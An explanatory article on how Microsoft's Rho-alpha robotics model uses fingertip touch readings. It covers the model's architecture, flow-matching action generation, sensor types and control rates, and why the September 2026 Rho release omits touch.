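# Tactile sensing in Microsoft's Rho-alpha robotics model

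## What Rho-alpha is and why touch matters to a robot

Rho-alpha (ρα) is a robot-control model that Microsoft Research announced on 21 January 2026. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Pull out the red wire", and produces the movements two robot arms need to carry it out. Microsoft derived it from Phi, its series of compact vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. In the announcement, *Advancing AI for the physical world*, Microsoft called Rho-alpha its first robotics model from that series. Most models of this kind work from camera images and language. Rho-alpha also uses tactile sensing, the measurement of contact at the robot's fingertips, and Microsoft said it was working to add force sensing.

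In September 2026 Microsoft released a family of models under the shorter name Rho, with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. These models take no touch input. The technical report on the release, *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists touch as future work.

### The January announcement

Microsoft announced Rho-alpha on a web page with short videos and promised a technical description "in the coming months". It invited organisations to apply to a Research Early Access Program to try the model on their own robots and tasks. It also said the model would reach Microsoft Foundry, its platform for hosted AI models, "at a later date". At the time, Microsoft was evaluating Rho-alpha on pairs of robot arms and on humanoid robots.

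Microsoft aimed Rho-alpha at bimanual manipulation, in which two arms coordinate to handle objects. The picture at the top of the announcement shows a robot holding down a power strip while it unplugs a small charger. In an interview for TechTalks' *Microsoft's new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics* (2026), Andrey Kolobov, a research manager at Microsoft Research, argued that industrial tasks such as folding laundry, packaging food and assembling parts go faster and more reliably with two arms than with one.

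According to the same article, Rho-alpha controls only arms and grippers. It cannot steer a wheeled base or control a humanoid's body, so a humanoid needs another system for standing and walking. Its training data also come mostly from two-fingered grippers, and a robot with a many-fingered hand or a suction cup would need extra training data.

### What the "plus" in VLA+ covers

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Bagaria and colleagues credit RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model, with establishing the approach. A typical VLA receives one or more camera images, the instruction and, usually, proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own arm and gripper positions. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. Each movement is a list of numbers that sets where a gripper should go, how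 it should turn and how far it should open. The robot's motors follow all or the first part of the chunk, then the model takes in new images and predicts another.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FTP-1*, describe a model with touch, which they built at Tsinghua University, the robotic-hand maker Sharpa and other institutions. Stripped of its time indices, their definition of the model fits on one line:

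A = π(ℓ, I, s, X)

Here ℓ is the instruction, I the camera images, s the proprioception and X the touch readings. The model π maps these inputs to the action chunk A. An ordinary VLA has the same form without X.

Microsoft labeled Rho-alpha a "VLA+", writing that the model "expands the set of perceptual and learning modalities" that VLAs typically use. Touch is only part of that expansion. An ordinary VLA learns from recorded demonstrations and then stops learning, but Microsoft wanted Rho-alpha to keep improving during use by learning from the corrections of an operator who briefly takes over the arms with a device such as a 3D mouse.

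Descriptions of this learning differ on whether the model could already do it. In January Microsoft said it was "working toward enabling" it, and that wording is the safest guide to what existed at the time. On the same day, The Robot Report's *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (2026) reported that, according to the company, the model can continually improve with human feedback. A later, undated product page, Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha*, describes a model that "learns continually from human teleoperation feedback during deployment", while still calling it an "early-access research model".

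Microsoft said from the start that Rho-alpha had a sense of touch, and was more guarded about its ability to learn from corrections. Yet the September release left out touch. It did include learning from corrections, which Bagaria and colleagues tested on a physical robot.

### What cameras miss at the moment of contact

For most of a reach, a camera is the right sensor because it shows where the object is, where the gripper is and what lies between them. Once the gripper takes hold, it covers the part of the object it is holding. *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey of the field by Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), notes that the object may drop out of view or change shape during contact, and that success may depend on where the contact is, whether it is stable and how large the force has become.

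Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* that people whose fingertips have gone numb struggle to strike a match or button a shirt, even though they can see clearly what they are doing. A robot that works by sight alone has much the same problem, because it cannot directly measure how hard it is pressing, whether its grasp is slipping or what is happening underneath a finger.

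A little arithmetic shows how much can hide in a picture. Suppose a two-fingered gripper holds an object of 0.3 kg, slightly less than a full drinks can, by its vertical sides. Gravity pulls the object down with a force of mg, or 0.3 × 9.81, which is about 2.9 newtons. Only friction holds it up. By Coulomb's friction law, a surface can resist a sideways pull of at most μ times the force that presses on it, where μ is the friction coefficient. If each finger presses with a force N, the two of them can carry 2μN between them. With a coefficient of 0.5, the object stays put only if

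N ≥ mg / (2μ) = (0.3 × 9.81) / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.9 newtons.

A grip of 4 newtons per finger can carry 4 newtons, comfortably more than the object's weight. With 2 newtons per finger, the grip can carry only 2, and the object will slide out. While the object still stands on the table, a photograph of each grip can look the same, and if the object is stiff, the gripper's measurement of its own opening will hardly differ either. During the lift, the fingers take over the weight from the table, and the 2-newton grip starts to slip when it is carrying about two thirds of the load. A camera shows the failure only once the object has begun to lag behind the fingers.

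A sensor in the fingertip can give the warning earlier. It needs to measure the force pressing straight into the fingertip (the normal force) and the force dragging along its surface (the shear force). In a steady hold, each finger carries half the weight, about 1.5 newtons of shear. With a normal force of 4 newtons, the ratio of shear to normal force is 0.37, safely under the friction coefficient of 0.5. At 3 newtons the ratio is 0.49, almost at the point of slipping, so the robot should squeeze harder.

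The force needed to hold an object keeps changing, and a fixed grip strong enough for the worst case would crush a paper cup and break many other objects. In this example, the minimum rises to about 3.5 newtons per finger if the arm accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared. If the surface is wet and the friction coefficient falls by half, the minimum doubles to 5.9 newtons.

Real robots can seldom make this calculation because, as Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2027) point out in *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, precise forces and friction coefficients are often unavailable. Researchers instead look for signs of slip: vibration, tiny movements of the object, or stretching of the sensor's soft surface. The best time to detect slip is when it is incipient, meaning that part of the contact patch is slipping while the rest still holds. Models that learn from data, such as Rho-alpha, typically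 skip the explicit physics and learn from examples which patterns of touch call for which movements.

How much touch matters depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues also tested π0.5, an open VLA from Physical Intelligence that has no sense of touch. It sometimes failed to press steadily when wiping a dish or flipping a book, and it pushed against a bottle cap without adjusting to the resistance. In simulation, though, it could mostly lift a bottle or a can using sight alone. Touch helps most when success depends on force or when the view is blocked. TechTalks gives the examples of handling a slippery object and inserting a plug behind a desk.

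### The main kinds of fingertip sensor

Xiang and colleagues describe every touch sensor as having a soft part that deforms under contact and a second part that turns this deformation into an electrical signal. The sensors measure only the deformation, so the robot's software must infer the contact from it.

In optical sensors such as GelSight and DIGIT, a small camera behind a gel pad films it as an object presses into the other side. The images are often detailed enough to show the fine shape of the object's surface. Some sensors also have markers printed on the gel, and tracking how they shift shows the sideways drag. The camera has to fit inside the finger, which adds bulk.

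Magnetic sensors are slimmer. *Visible Touch* (2026) describes one that is 4 millimetres thick and costs under $50 to assemble. Nine small magnets sit in a three-by-three grid inside a soft silicone pad, above nine matching magnetometers. Pushing on the pad moves the magnets, and each magnetometer records the change in the magnetic field along three axes, so every reading gives 27 numbers per finger. The combined signal across the grid rises or falls consistently as the normal force grows. ReSkin and AnySkin, which Han and colleagues cite, work on the same principle.

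Resistive and capacitive pads consist of a grid of cells, called taxels, whose electrical resistance or capacitance changes under pressure. Xiang and colleagues report that these arrays usually have 4 to 100 taxels spaced several millimetres apart, which is enough to detect the rough shape of a contact but too coarse for texture. Most measure only normal force. Such a pad could easily distinguish a 2-newton grip from a 4-newton one, but it could not measure the ratio of shear to normal force that indicates an impending slip. *OpenTac* (2026) addresses this by adding a structured, flexible layer on top of a pressure-sensitive film. The layer spreads a sideways pull across neighbouring taxels so that software can estimate both shear and normal force.

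Different touch sensors produce pictures, magnetic readings or pressure maps, which have little in common as data. Han and colleagues write that a reading from one sensor "means nothing" to a model that learned from another. The choice of sensor therefore matters to anyone who wants to use a touch-equipped model on a different robot. Microsoft did not name the sensor in its January announcement. Kolobov told TechTalks that touch supplied "information on the currently applied forces at the gripper fingertips". That sounds more like a few force values than a raw image from a gel sensor, but software can estimate forces from any of these sensors, so the remark does not identify which one Microsoft used.

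### Touch, force and proprioception

Besides touch, robots can detect contact through proprioception and force sensing. Proprioception tracks the angles of the joints, the position of the gripper in space, and the gap between its fingers. Force sensing measures the forces and torques on the arm as a whole, usually with a sensor at the wrist or in the joints, though some systems estimate them from motor current. Tactile sensing is more local, measuring where pressure falls on the fingertip and how the surface deforms.

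When a robot tries to push a peg into a hole and the peg catches on the rim, proprioception shows that the arm has stopped a few millimetres short of its target. A wrist sensor registers a force back along the peg, and perhaps a twist whose direction hints at which way the peg is misaligned. Fingertip sensors can show that the peg has tilted or slid in the grip, which matters for the next attempt and which the wrist sensor cannot isolate.

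A force sensor in the wrist cannot measure how hard two fingers pinch an object from opposite sides, because their forces cancel out within the hand. Its reading is the same for a grip of 2 newtons as for a grip of 4, as long as the object stays in place. Distinguishing the two requires a measurement at the fingers or in the motor that closes them.

Researchers differ on whether force sensing counts as touch. Shan and colleagues separate the two, treating force as global information about contact and touch as local information. Xiang and colleagues count a wrist force sensor as a tactile sensor, and Yuan and colleagues feed wrist forces into their model as another form of touch. In January, Microsoft treated touch as already present in Rho-alpha and force as still to come, but defined neither. Since the touch readings already conveyed forces at the fingertips, according to Kolobov, the missing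 "force" most plausibly meant the loads on the arms.

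## How touch readings reach the part of the model that moves the arms

Rho-alpha has two main parts. A large vision-language model, the backbone, interprets the camera images and the instruction. A much smaller network attached to it, the action expert, generates the movements. Touch readings skip the backbone and go to the action expert. Most of the public information about this arrangement comes from a January 2026 TechTalks interview with Kolobov, the project lead.

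### Kolobov's description of the touch pathway

"The model treats tactile as a continuous data source," Kolobov said. The action expert receives the fingertip forces and combines them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the images, the text and the robot's proprioception.

According to Kolobov, Microsoft feeds touch and similar senses into the action expert to make the model "more reactive and adaptive". The action expert is "a small fraction of the overall architecture", so it takes less time to run than the whole model. In the long term, Kolobov wants all or part of the action expert to process touch and proprioception at a significantly higher rate than images and language.

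Since this was still a goal in January, touch probably did not yet have a much faster loop of its own. TechTalks wrote that the robot can react to resistance "instantly", which goes further than Kolobov's quoted remarks. Skipping the backbone removes one source of delay, but delay also depends on how often the action expert runs and how long the arms follow an old plan before getting a new one.

Microsoft did not publish how large the January model's action expert was, how it generated movements or how long its action chunks were. The closest published description is the September 2026 report by Bagaria and colleagues on the Rho models, which also pair a Phi-family backbone with an action expert but take no touch input. The January model may have differed in any of the details that follow.

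### From camera images to an action chunk

Rho's backbone has 4.68 billion parameters and its action expert has 542 million. Each time the robot needs a new action chunk, its software sends the model the latest images, the instruction and the positions of the arms.

The backbone runs first, and only once per query. It receives up to three camera views, each resized to 256 by 256 pixels and cut into 256 small patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, so three cameras produce 768 lists, and the words of the instruction add some more. The backbone's layers then relate the patches and words, which is how "the red wire" becomes linked to a particular place in the picture. Rho converts the output of the 14th of the language model's 32 layers to the format that the action expert uses.

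Proprioception, the measurements of the arms and grippers, goes directly into the action expert. A single matrix multiplication, with weights learned in training, first turns these measurements into a list of 2,048 numbers. Kolobov described this kind of shortcut for touch. Fingertip forces could enter the same way, as another list of numbers alongside proprioception, but Microsoft has not said whether Rho-alpha handled them like this.

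The action chunk begins as random noise. In pretraining it is a grid of 50 time steps with 32 numbers each. A two-armed robot uses 20 of the 32. For each arm, three numbers set the change in position, six set the orientation and one sets the gripper opening. The other 12 are padding that leaves room for other robots.

The action expert then refines the noise in ten passes, all using the same backbone output. In each of its 12 blocks, the time steps of the chunk exchange information with one another and with the proprioception, then draw on the backbone's output. Finally, the software removes the padding and converts the numbers into commands for the arms.

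An action expert has to be small to run often, and Bagaria and colleagues found that they could shrink theirs with almost no drop in success rate. Their first version had 1.65 billion parameters and succeeded in 67.3% of trials on RoboEval, a simulated benchmark of eight two-armed tasks. The final version, with a third of the parameters, succeeded in 67.1%. Narrowing the network lowered the success rate more, as versions half as wide reached at most 64.2%. The wider network's advantage was largest on difficult contact and precision tasks, such as lifting a flat book off a table.

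### How flow matching turns noise into movement

The ten passes follow a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a chunk of movements from a demonstration, a, and a chunk of random noise, ε, and blends them:

xₜ = tε + (1 − t)a

As t increases from 0 to 1, the blend changes from the demonstrated movement to pure noise at a constant rate of ε − a, called the velocity. The action expert receives the blend, t and the robot's observations, and learns to predict this velocity. The training penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities.

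To generate a new movement, the software starts with fresh noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0 in ten Euler steps. An Euler step treats the velocity as constant for a short stretch, moves the chunk accordingly and then asks for a new prediction:

x ← x − 0.1 × v

For example, one number in the chunk might have a correct value of 0.6 and a starting noise value of −1.4, on a scale where −1 and 1 mark roughly the smallest and largest values in the training data. The velocity is the noise minus the correct value, or −1.4 − 0.6 = −2.0. Each of the ten steps subtracts a tenth of the velocity, which adds 0.2 to the number, so it ends at 0.6.

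One big step would be enough if the predictions were perfect, but they are uncertain because demonstrators do not always respond to the same situation in the same way. For example, when a plug rests against the rim of a socket, half the demonstrators might shift it left and half right. At t = 1 the blend is pure noise and contains no information about which movement to make, so the prediction with the smallest expected error points to the average of the two, which is not to shift the plug at all. After a step or two the blend leans slightly to one side by chance, the next predictions follow that lean, and the finished chunk usually ends up close to one of the demonstrated movements instead of halfway between them.

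Touch would give the action expert another observation to use when it predicts the velocity. Suppose the plug hides its prongs, so that the images look the same whether the prongs are sliding in or have caught on the plastic. In some demonstrations with these images the operator kept pushing, and in others the operator backed off. Without touch, the random starting noise largely determines which of the two the robot imitates. If the fingertip forces differ between the two cases, an action expert that receives them can learn to keep pushing when the prongs are sliding in and back off when they have caught.

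In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a model in which touch takes much the same route as in Kolobov's description. They started from π0.5, whose action expert also uses flow matching. Images and words go through the backbone, while 60 lists of numbers derived from touch enter the action expert alongside the proprioception. Those lists cover the current reading and the ones from four and eight control steps earlier, so the network can detect a force that is growing as well as one that is already large.

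An action expert that receives touch readings may not learn to use them, because flow matching trains it only to produce the right movement, whatever input it relies on. When Li and colleagues removed the touch input from several existing models at test time, some of them succeeded almost as often as before. Their explanation is that cameras and past movements already predict much of what a touch sensor measures. When a gripper closes on an object, for instance, the gel in its fingertips is bound to deform. They therefore also trained their own model to predict the part of the coming change in touch that images and movements could not explain.

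### Why the rate of touch readings matters

Bagaria and colleagues trained Rho on chunks that cover about one second of movement. By default, the robot executes half of a chunk before querying the model again. That is 25 of 50 steps in the pretraining setup, and 16 of 32 or 8 of 16 in two simulated benchmarks.

A simple calculation shows what this could mean for touch. It is an illustration, not a measurement of Rho-alpha. Suppose the model reads touch only when it plans a chunk, and the arms then carry out half a second of it. A plug moving at 20 millimetres per second meets the rim of the socket just after the reading. The arm keeps following its plan, which covers another

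20 mm/s × 0.5 s = 10 mm

before the next touch reading can count. That is far more than the play between a plug's prongs and the holes of a socket.

The plug cannot travel 10 millimetres into solid plastic. Many robots use impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if a spring were pulling it towards a target position. The September team used it on its UR5e arms, the type shown in Microsoft's January videos of plug insertion and toolbox packing. Under this control, the plug stops at the rim while the target keeps moving, and the arm pushes harder as the gap grows. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a gap of 10 millimetres adds 10 newtons of force, which could tilt the plug in the grip or push the socket away.

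The easiest remedy is to execute less of each chunk before replanning. The September team ran its UR5e arms at 18 commands per second, and at that rate the same plug would cover these distances between readings:

| Commands executed before replanning | Time between readings | Distance at 20 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 s | 10.0 mm |
| 6 | 0.33 s | 6.7 mm |
| 3 | 0.17 s | 3.3 mm |
| 1 | 0.06 s | 1.1 mm |

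The table leaves out how long the model takes to produce a plan. Each new plan requires another run of the backbone, and if the arms finish their current commands before that run ends, they have to stop and wait. Frequent replanning can also make the movement jerky. Each chunk starts from new random noise, so one plan may move the plug left and the next may move it right. Longer chunks avoid some of this, and Bagaria and colleagues note that predicting several movements at once can reduce how much small errors build up.

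With asynchronous replanning, the model works on the next chunk while the arms are still executing the current one. The AI newsletter Turing Post describes this in SmolVLA, a small Hugging Face model that can maintain a high control rate on modest hardware. Rho can do something similar with real-time chunking, which also smooths the transition between chunks.

Suppose each query takes 0.1 seconds and the queries run back to back. If contact happens just after a reading, the next reading comes up to 0.1 seconds later, and the model takes another 0.1 seconds to turn it into movement. In those 0.2 seconds, the plug's target moves 4 millimetres instead of 10. The arms no longer have to wait for the model, but even the newest plan uses a reading taken one query earlier.

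Kolobov's long-term aim would cut the delay further. The software could keep the backbone's last output and rerun only the action expert whenever new touch readings arrive. Rho's design would suit this, since the action expert already reuses one backbone output for all ten of its passes. The action expert would still need a touch input and training to handle touch readings that are newer than the images.

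*T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that plans 16 movements at a time and also uses ten Euler steps. The first six steps run once per plan. A separate touch network runs the last four and repeats them with new touch readings after every four movements, reusing the stored camera and instruction information. The robot can therefore correct each plan three times before it needs the next one.

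Helix, Figure's model for humanoid robots, separates the two speeds more sharply. According to Turing Post, a network of 7 billion parameters interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and one of 80 million parameters controls the upper body 200 times a second. A plug moving at 20 millimetres per second travels only a tenth of a millimetre between the faster network's updates. That network uses camera images and the robot's own state, so Helix is an example of the two speeds but not of using touch.

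Even with a fast touch loop, the model's information about the scene becomes outdated between runs of the backbone. If someone moves the power strip, new touch readings will not show where the socket is now. Touch readings help most once the gripper holds the plug and the remaining errors are small.

Some contact events, such as brief slips, can also begin and end between two plans, before the model takes its next reading. Keeping a short history of readings, as both *TacInno* and *T-Rex* do, lets the model detect a slip afterwards and tighten the grip, but it does not make the first response any earlier.

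### Can touch become discrete tokens?

TechTalks explained the touch pathway partly by saying that touch is a high-frequency, continuous signal that "can't be represented as discrete tokens". This claim is the article's own, and Kolobov is quoted as saying only that the model treats touch as continuous.

The claim is wrong as a general statement. A discrete token is an entry from a fixed list, like a word in a vocabulary, and rounding can turn any measurement into one. If a sensor measures forces from 0 to 10 newtons, 256 tokens can divide that range into steps of about 0.04 newtons. The rounding error is at most 0.02 newtons, which is negligible compared with the difference between a 2-newton and a 4-newton grip.

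Some systems convert touch readings into discrete tokens or codes. *FG-CLTP* (2026) divides the depth of a contact, its area and the direction in which the sensor's surface deforms into small ranges, and adds a token for each range to a language encoder's vocabulary. Other models learn a list of touch patterns and replace each reading with the closest entry. Li and colleagues compress the unexplained part of a change in touch into four tokens with 16 possible values each, which gives 65,536 combinations. Their model only learns to predict this code, but they also describe ResTacVLA, which takes discrete touch codes as input. Niu and colleagues use codes for the recent history of forces and a continuous value for the current force.

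Robot movements are continuous, like touch, and models turn them into tokens too. RT-2 generated its movements this way. VLA-0, an NVIDIA model that Turing Post describes, outputs each part of a movement as a whole number in ordinary text, using a range such as 0 to 1,000.

In Rho, image patches enter the language model as continuous lists of numbers. Bagaria and colleagues call these "soft tokens" because they take the place of word tokens without coming from a fixed vocabulary. TechTalks contrasted touch with images and text, which it said most models convert into discrete units, but that contrast does not hold for images in Rho. If Rho-alpha treated images the same way, both images and touch were continuous, and touch differed because it bypassed the backbone.

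Keeping touch readings continuous preserves small changes in force that rounding could erase, and it avoids the need to design or train a list of codes. How quickly the readings arrive depends on their route through the model. A discrete touch token would arrive as quickly as a continuous reading if both went straight to the action expert, and even a continuous reading would arrive late if it went through the backbone.

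Sending touch readings around the backbone also suits the way these models learn. A vision-language model starts out with no training on touch, and the September training recipe is meant to preserve what the backbone has already learned. In pretraining, the backbone's learning rate is a hundredth of the action expert's. The action expert starts from random values, so it would learn to use touch along with all its other inputs.

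One drawback is that the backbone interprets the instruction without information from the fingertips. This hardly matters for "Pull out the red wire", because a camera can find the red wire, but it matters more for "Give me the softer sponge". The action expert, a small network with no language training of its own, would have to connect the word "softer" with the force readings by itself. *FG-CLTP* addresses this problem by training on touch readings paired with written descriptions, including words for actions such as sliding and twisting.

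### The sensors on Microsoft's robot

Microsoft has not named the touch sensors or disclosed their output or reading rate. It described the machine in its plug and toolbox videos only as a "tactile sensor-equipped dual-UR5e-arm setup". The UR5e is a six-joint arm made by Universal Robots.

Robotiq's commercial touch-sensing fingertips for its 2F grippers would fit a robot of this kind. Bagaria and colleagues list Robotiq 2F-85 two-fingered grippers on the pair of UR5e arms they used for the September models. *Robotiq brings sense of touch to physical AI* (Demaitre, 2026) reported on the fingertips on 27 January, six days after Microsoft's announcement. According to Rocking Robots' *Robotiq launches tactile fingertips for 2F grippers*, each fingertip has a four-by-seven grid of pressure cells, a separate channel that checks for tiny slips 1,000 times a second, and a motion sensor. No evidence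 links these fingertips to Rho-alpha. Microsoft had published its videos before the launch, and the January robot may have had different grippers.

The type of sensor affects how touch can enter the action expert. If each of the four fingertips on a two-armed robot measured force along three axes, a reading would be 12 numbers. A 28-cell grid on each fingertip would give 112. Either reading would be small enough for a single matrix multiplication like the one Rho uses for proprioception. Images from a gel sensor would normally need their own encoder first.

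The sensor's reading rate limits how fast the robot can react. If a model reads touch only when it plans, and it plans every half second, it would use one of the 500 readings that a sensor taking 1,000 readings a second produces in that time. If the sensor takes only ten readings a second, an action expert running 200 times a second would receive the same reading 20 times in a row. Without the sensor's rate and the time between plans, nobody outside Microsoft can calculate how quickly Rho-alpha responded to contact.

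## The September 2026 release, which takes no touch input

The Rho release consists of four sets of trained parameters, none with an input for touch. Rho-base is the general model. Rho-YAM-Box, Rho-UR-AI-Trainer and Rho-FR3-Duo are versions of it trained further, each for one type of two-armed robot.

### What the released models receive

Besides the instruction and proprioception, Rho takes up to three colour camera views. The three robots that Bagaria and colleagues describe already use all of them, with one fixed camera that looks at the workspace and one camera on each wrist. Each query uses only the current images and measurements, with no record of earlier ones. The robots differ in their arms, their control rates and the amount of training data behind them:

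| Version | Arms | Commands per second | Recorded demonstrations | Task families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-YAM-Box | Two six-joint YAM arms from I2RT | 30 | About 300 hours | 65 |
| Rho-UR-AI-Trainer | Two six-joint UR5e arms from Universal Robots | 18 | About 260 hours, plus 36 simulated | 28 |
| Rho-FR3-Duo | Two seven-joint Franka Research 3 arms | 30 | About 280 hours | 19 |

Even without touch or force readings, Rho does well compared with open models. On the simulated benchmark RoboEval, the fully pretrained Rho-base succeeded in 73.4% of trials after training on the tasks, compared with 67% for the next best model, π0.5. Rho averaged 0.48 slips per trial, while the three other models averaged between 0.47 and 0.54. Its average rose to 1.37 when the task was to close the flaps of a box.

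In tests on the Franka arms, stacking tumblers was harder than unstacking them, and putting test tubes into a rack was harder than taking them out. Rho-FR3-Duo finished the stacking task in 70% of trials but completed 86% of the task's stages on average. Bagaria and colleagues take this as a sign that many failed attempts reached the final alignment or placement. Touch might help at that point, but without a touch-equipped version to compare, nobody can tell how many of those failures it would have prevented.

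### Training for one type of robot

Rho's training has three stages. Pretraining uses recordings from more than a dozen types of robot. The next stage, which Bagaria and colleagues call embodiment midtraining, produces the three robot-specific versions by concentrating on a single type of robot for each. In the last stage, finetuning, a user trains one of these versions on demonstrations of a particular task.

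Midtraining is meant to teach the model how a robot moves and what its cameras show, across many tasks. The model goes through the recordings twice. One training batch in ten contains questions about images instead of robot movements, which helps the backbone retain what it knows about pictures and language. The UR AI Trainer recordings include only about nine hours per task family. Bagaria and colleagues say this is generally too little for the model to master a long, precise task, but enough to show it a wide range of movements.

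In a simulation of two UR5e arms, one copy of Rho-base was midtrained on 45 tasks and another was not, and both then learned five new tasks. The midtrained copy needed about half as much finetuning data to reach the same success rate. With a quarter of the available demonstrations, for example, it did as well as the other copy did with half of them. The advantage shrank as finetuning data increased. Midtraining also helped a physical pair of Franka arms learn to insert a plug.

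The same reasoning should apply to touch. Fingertip sensors vary between robots at least as much as cameras do, so midtraining would be a natural stage for a model to learn to interpret their readings. The released versions went through midtraining without any touch readings.

### Touch as future work

In their section on future work, Bagaria and colleagues give touch as an example of feedback that robotics models have used little or not at all. They attribute this to the sensors, which lack a common standard, have technical shortcomings and are rare on robots in use, so researchers have been unable to collect large amounts of touch data. Microsoft had also said in January that training data with tactile feedback were especially scarce and that it was using simulation to help fill the gap.

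Bagaria and colleagues expect the situation to improve as more robots get humanoid hands and as touch datasets (such as the one behind FTP-1) and methods of simulating data become available. They see "great potential" in adapting Rho to "accept and process tactile feedback", which they expect to make it more robust and dexterous.

The whole field has been slow to adopt touch for these reasons, but they do not fully explain why Rho does not use it, because Microsoft had the hardware and had tried to use it. An appendix on individual contributions credits Tess Hellebrekers with setting up the UR AI Trainer, including its "tactile sensing hardware". Hellebrekers also tried several ways of building touch into Rho, but the technical report does not describe them.

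The appendix does not report the results of those experiments. Touch may have improved the model too little, or Microsoft may have had too few recordings with touch to train a general model. Microsoft may also have wanted the release to suit common hardware. It chose three robots typical of research labs and industry, and a model that depended on touch would be less useful to labs whose grippers have no touch sensors.

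The appendix describes another unreleased line of work, versions of Rho based on world-action models, as "still undergoing evaluation". These models predict future video along with the robot's movements. The appendix gives no such status for the touch experiments.

### How Rho relates to Rho-alpha

Rho and Rho-alpha clearly come from the same project, although Bagaria and colleagues never use the name Rho-alpha or present Rho as its successor. Kolobov led both, and both descend from Microsoft's Phi models, control two arms, and are designed to learn from an operator's corrections. In the technical report, Bagaria and colleagues also thank Teradyne Robotics, the parent company of Universal Robots, as a participant in the Early Access Program that Microsoft opened when it announced Rho-alpha.

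Rho may be a different model from Rho-alpha. Its backbone is a smaller model distilled from Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, meaning that it learned from that model. Microsoft published the technical report on Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B in March 2026, two months after it announced Rho-alpha. Microsoft may have had an earlier version in house by then, but Rho-alpha could equally have had a different backbone. Rho's test results are therefore weak evidence of what Rho-alpha could do, particularly with touch.

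The name can cause confusion as well, since Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), an unrelated model, also outputs robot actions.

### What the public can use

Microsoft continued to advertise touch between the announcement and the release. In February 2026, the Rho-alpha page on its Azure AI labs site repeated the January statements about touch, force and a later release on Foundry. By July, Microsoft had rewritten the page. The new version still listed touch as a key capability but no longer mentioned force, and it had a link to try Rho-alpha on Foundry.

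The link alone does not show that outsiders could run a model with touch. The July page still described Rho-alpha as an early-access research model, and it did not list the sensors a user would need or explain how to connect them.

The four models in the September release are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The code for finetuning them, adapting them through corrections and testing them is on GitHub under the name "rhobotics". Microsoft also released about 2,000 demonstrations on BusyBox, a box of buttons, switches, sliders and wires that it uses to test robots. Many of the other recordings used to train the three robot-specific versions are proprietary.

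As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have released a version of Rho with touch, or the weights of Rho-alpha.

### What adding touch would take

The options below for adding touch to Rho are inferences from the model's design, as described by Bagaria and colleagues. Their technical report gives no instructions for adding touch and contains no tests of these options.

A user would first need fingertip sensors and new demonstrations recorded with them. The model cannot learn how touch relates to movement from recordings made without touch sensors, such as those of BusyBox.

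The simplest way to add touch data is to put it in the list of numbers that carries proprioception, which can hold up to 32 values. If two arms use 20 of those values, as they do in Rho's actions, 12 remain for touch.

Twelve numbers are enough for simple force readings from the four fingertips of two grippers, but not for detailed touch data:

| Reading from each fingertip | Numbers for four fingertips | Fits in 12 places? |
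|---|---|---|
| Normal force | 4 | Yes |
| Normal force now and at two earlier moments | 12 | Yes |
| Force along three axes | 12 | Yes |
| Nine magnetometers with three axes each | 108 | No |
| Grid of 28 pressure cells | 112 | No |
| Gel image of 64 by 64 grey pixels | 16,384 | No |

Rho receives only the current measurements, so a user who wants it to detect a growing force has to include earlier readings in the list. The list is too short to hold both those readings and forces along three axes. Software could first shrink a larger reading, for instance by adding up the pressure on all 28 cells of a fingertip, but this would discard the shape of the contact.

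The spare places are available, but the model has probably not learned to use them. The calculation that turns the list of measurements, s, into an input for the action expert, h, has the form

h = Ws + b,

where W is a table of learned weights and b is a list of learned offsets. Each column of W belongs to one place in the list. During training, the signal that adjusts a column is multiplied by the value in its place. If the unused places always contained zeros, which is the usual way to pad a list, their columns received no signal and learned nothing.

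Finetuning would have to train those columns from scratch. The user could set them to zero first, so that the model starts out behaving exactly as the released version does. Touch readings would then affect its movements only as training adjusted the weights.

The readings also need a suitable scale. In pretraining, Rho's software scales each proprioceptive measurement so that its 1st and 99th percentiles become −1 and 1. A fingertip force might stay between 0 and 5 newtons for almost the whole recording but jump to 20 newtons when a part jams. If 0 newtons becomes −1 and 5 becomes 1, 20 becomes 7, far outside the network's usual input range. A user might choose a wider scale, or compress large forces, so that a jam remains distinguishable without producing such an extreme input.

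Images from a gel sensor would have to enter the model another way. Rho could treat them as extra camera views, but the robots already use the three views that pretraining allowed for. Four fingertip images would bring the total to seven, and at 256 patches per image, the backbone would have to process 1,792 patches instead of 768. Touch data would also pass through the large, slow part of the model, something Kolobov's design for Rho-alpha avoided.

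A better option would be a separate encoder, a small network that turns the gel images into one or more lists of 2,048 numbers. The action expert could receive these alongside proprioception, much as it does in Li and colleagues' *TacInno* model. This would require changes to the model's code and further training.

The amount of data needed is harder to estimate. For their tests on the UR AI Trainer and the Franka arms, Bagaria and colleagues finetuned Rho on roughly 100 to 300 demonstrations for each task or pair of related tasks. If touch were added only during finetuning, the same demonstrations would have to teach the model both the task and what the new readings mean. That might be enough for one task with a few force values. Teaching touch more broadly would probably mean repeating midtraining with sensors on the robot, and 260 hours of demonstrations would take one robot more than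 six weeks at eight hours per working day.

Rho's method of learning from corrections suggests an experiment that would take fewer resources. A small added network sets the action expert's starting noise, which would otherwise be random. Its inputs are proprioception and a summary of the backbone's features from the images and instruction. When an operator corrects the robot, the software works backwards from the corrected movement to find the noise that would have produced it. It then trains the small network to output that noise in similar situations, leaving the rest of Rho unchanged.

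A user could give touch readings only to this small network. When a plug blocks the view of its prongs, the fingertip forces could help the network choose noise that leads the robot to push on or back off. Bagaria and colleagues used only 15 corrected episodes per task on their physical robot, though without touch input. The small network can only select from movements the action expert can already generate, so it could not teach the robot a new way to respond to contact.

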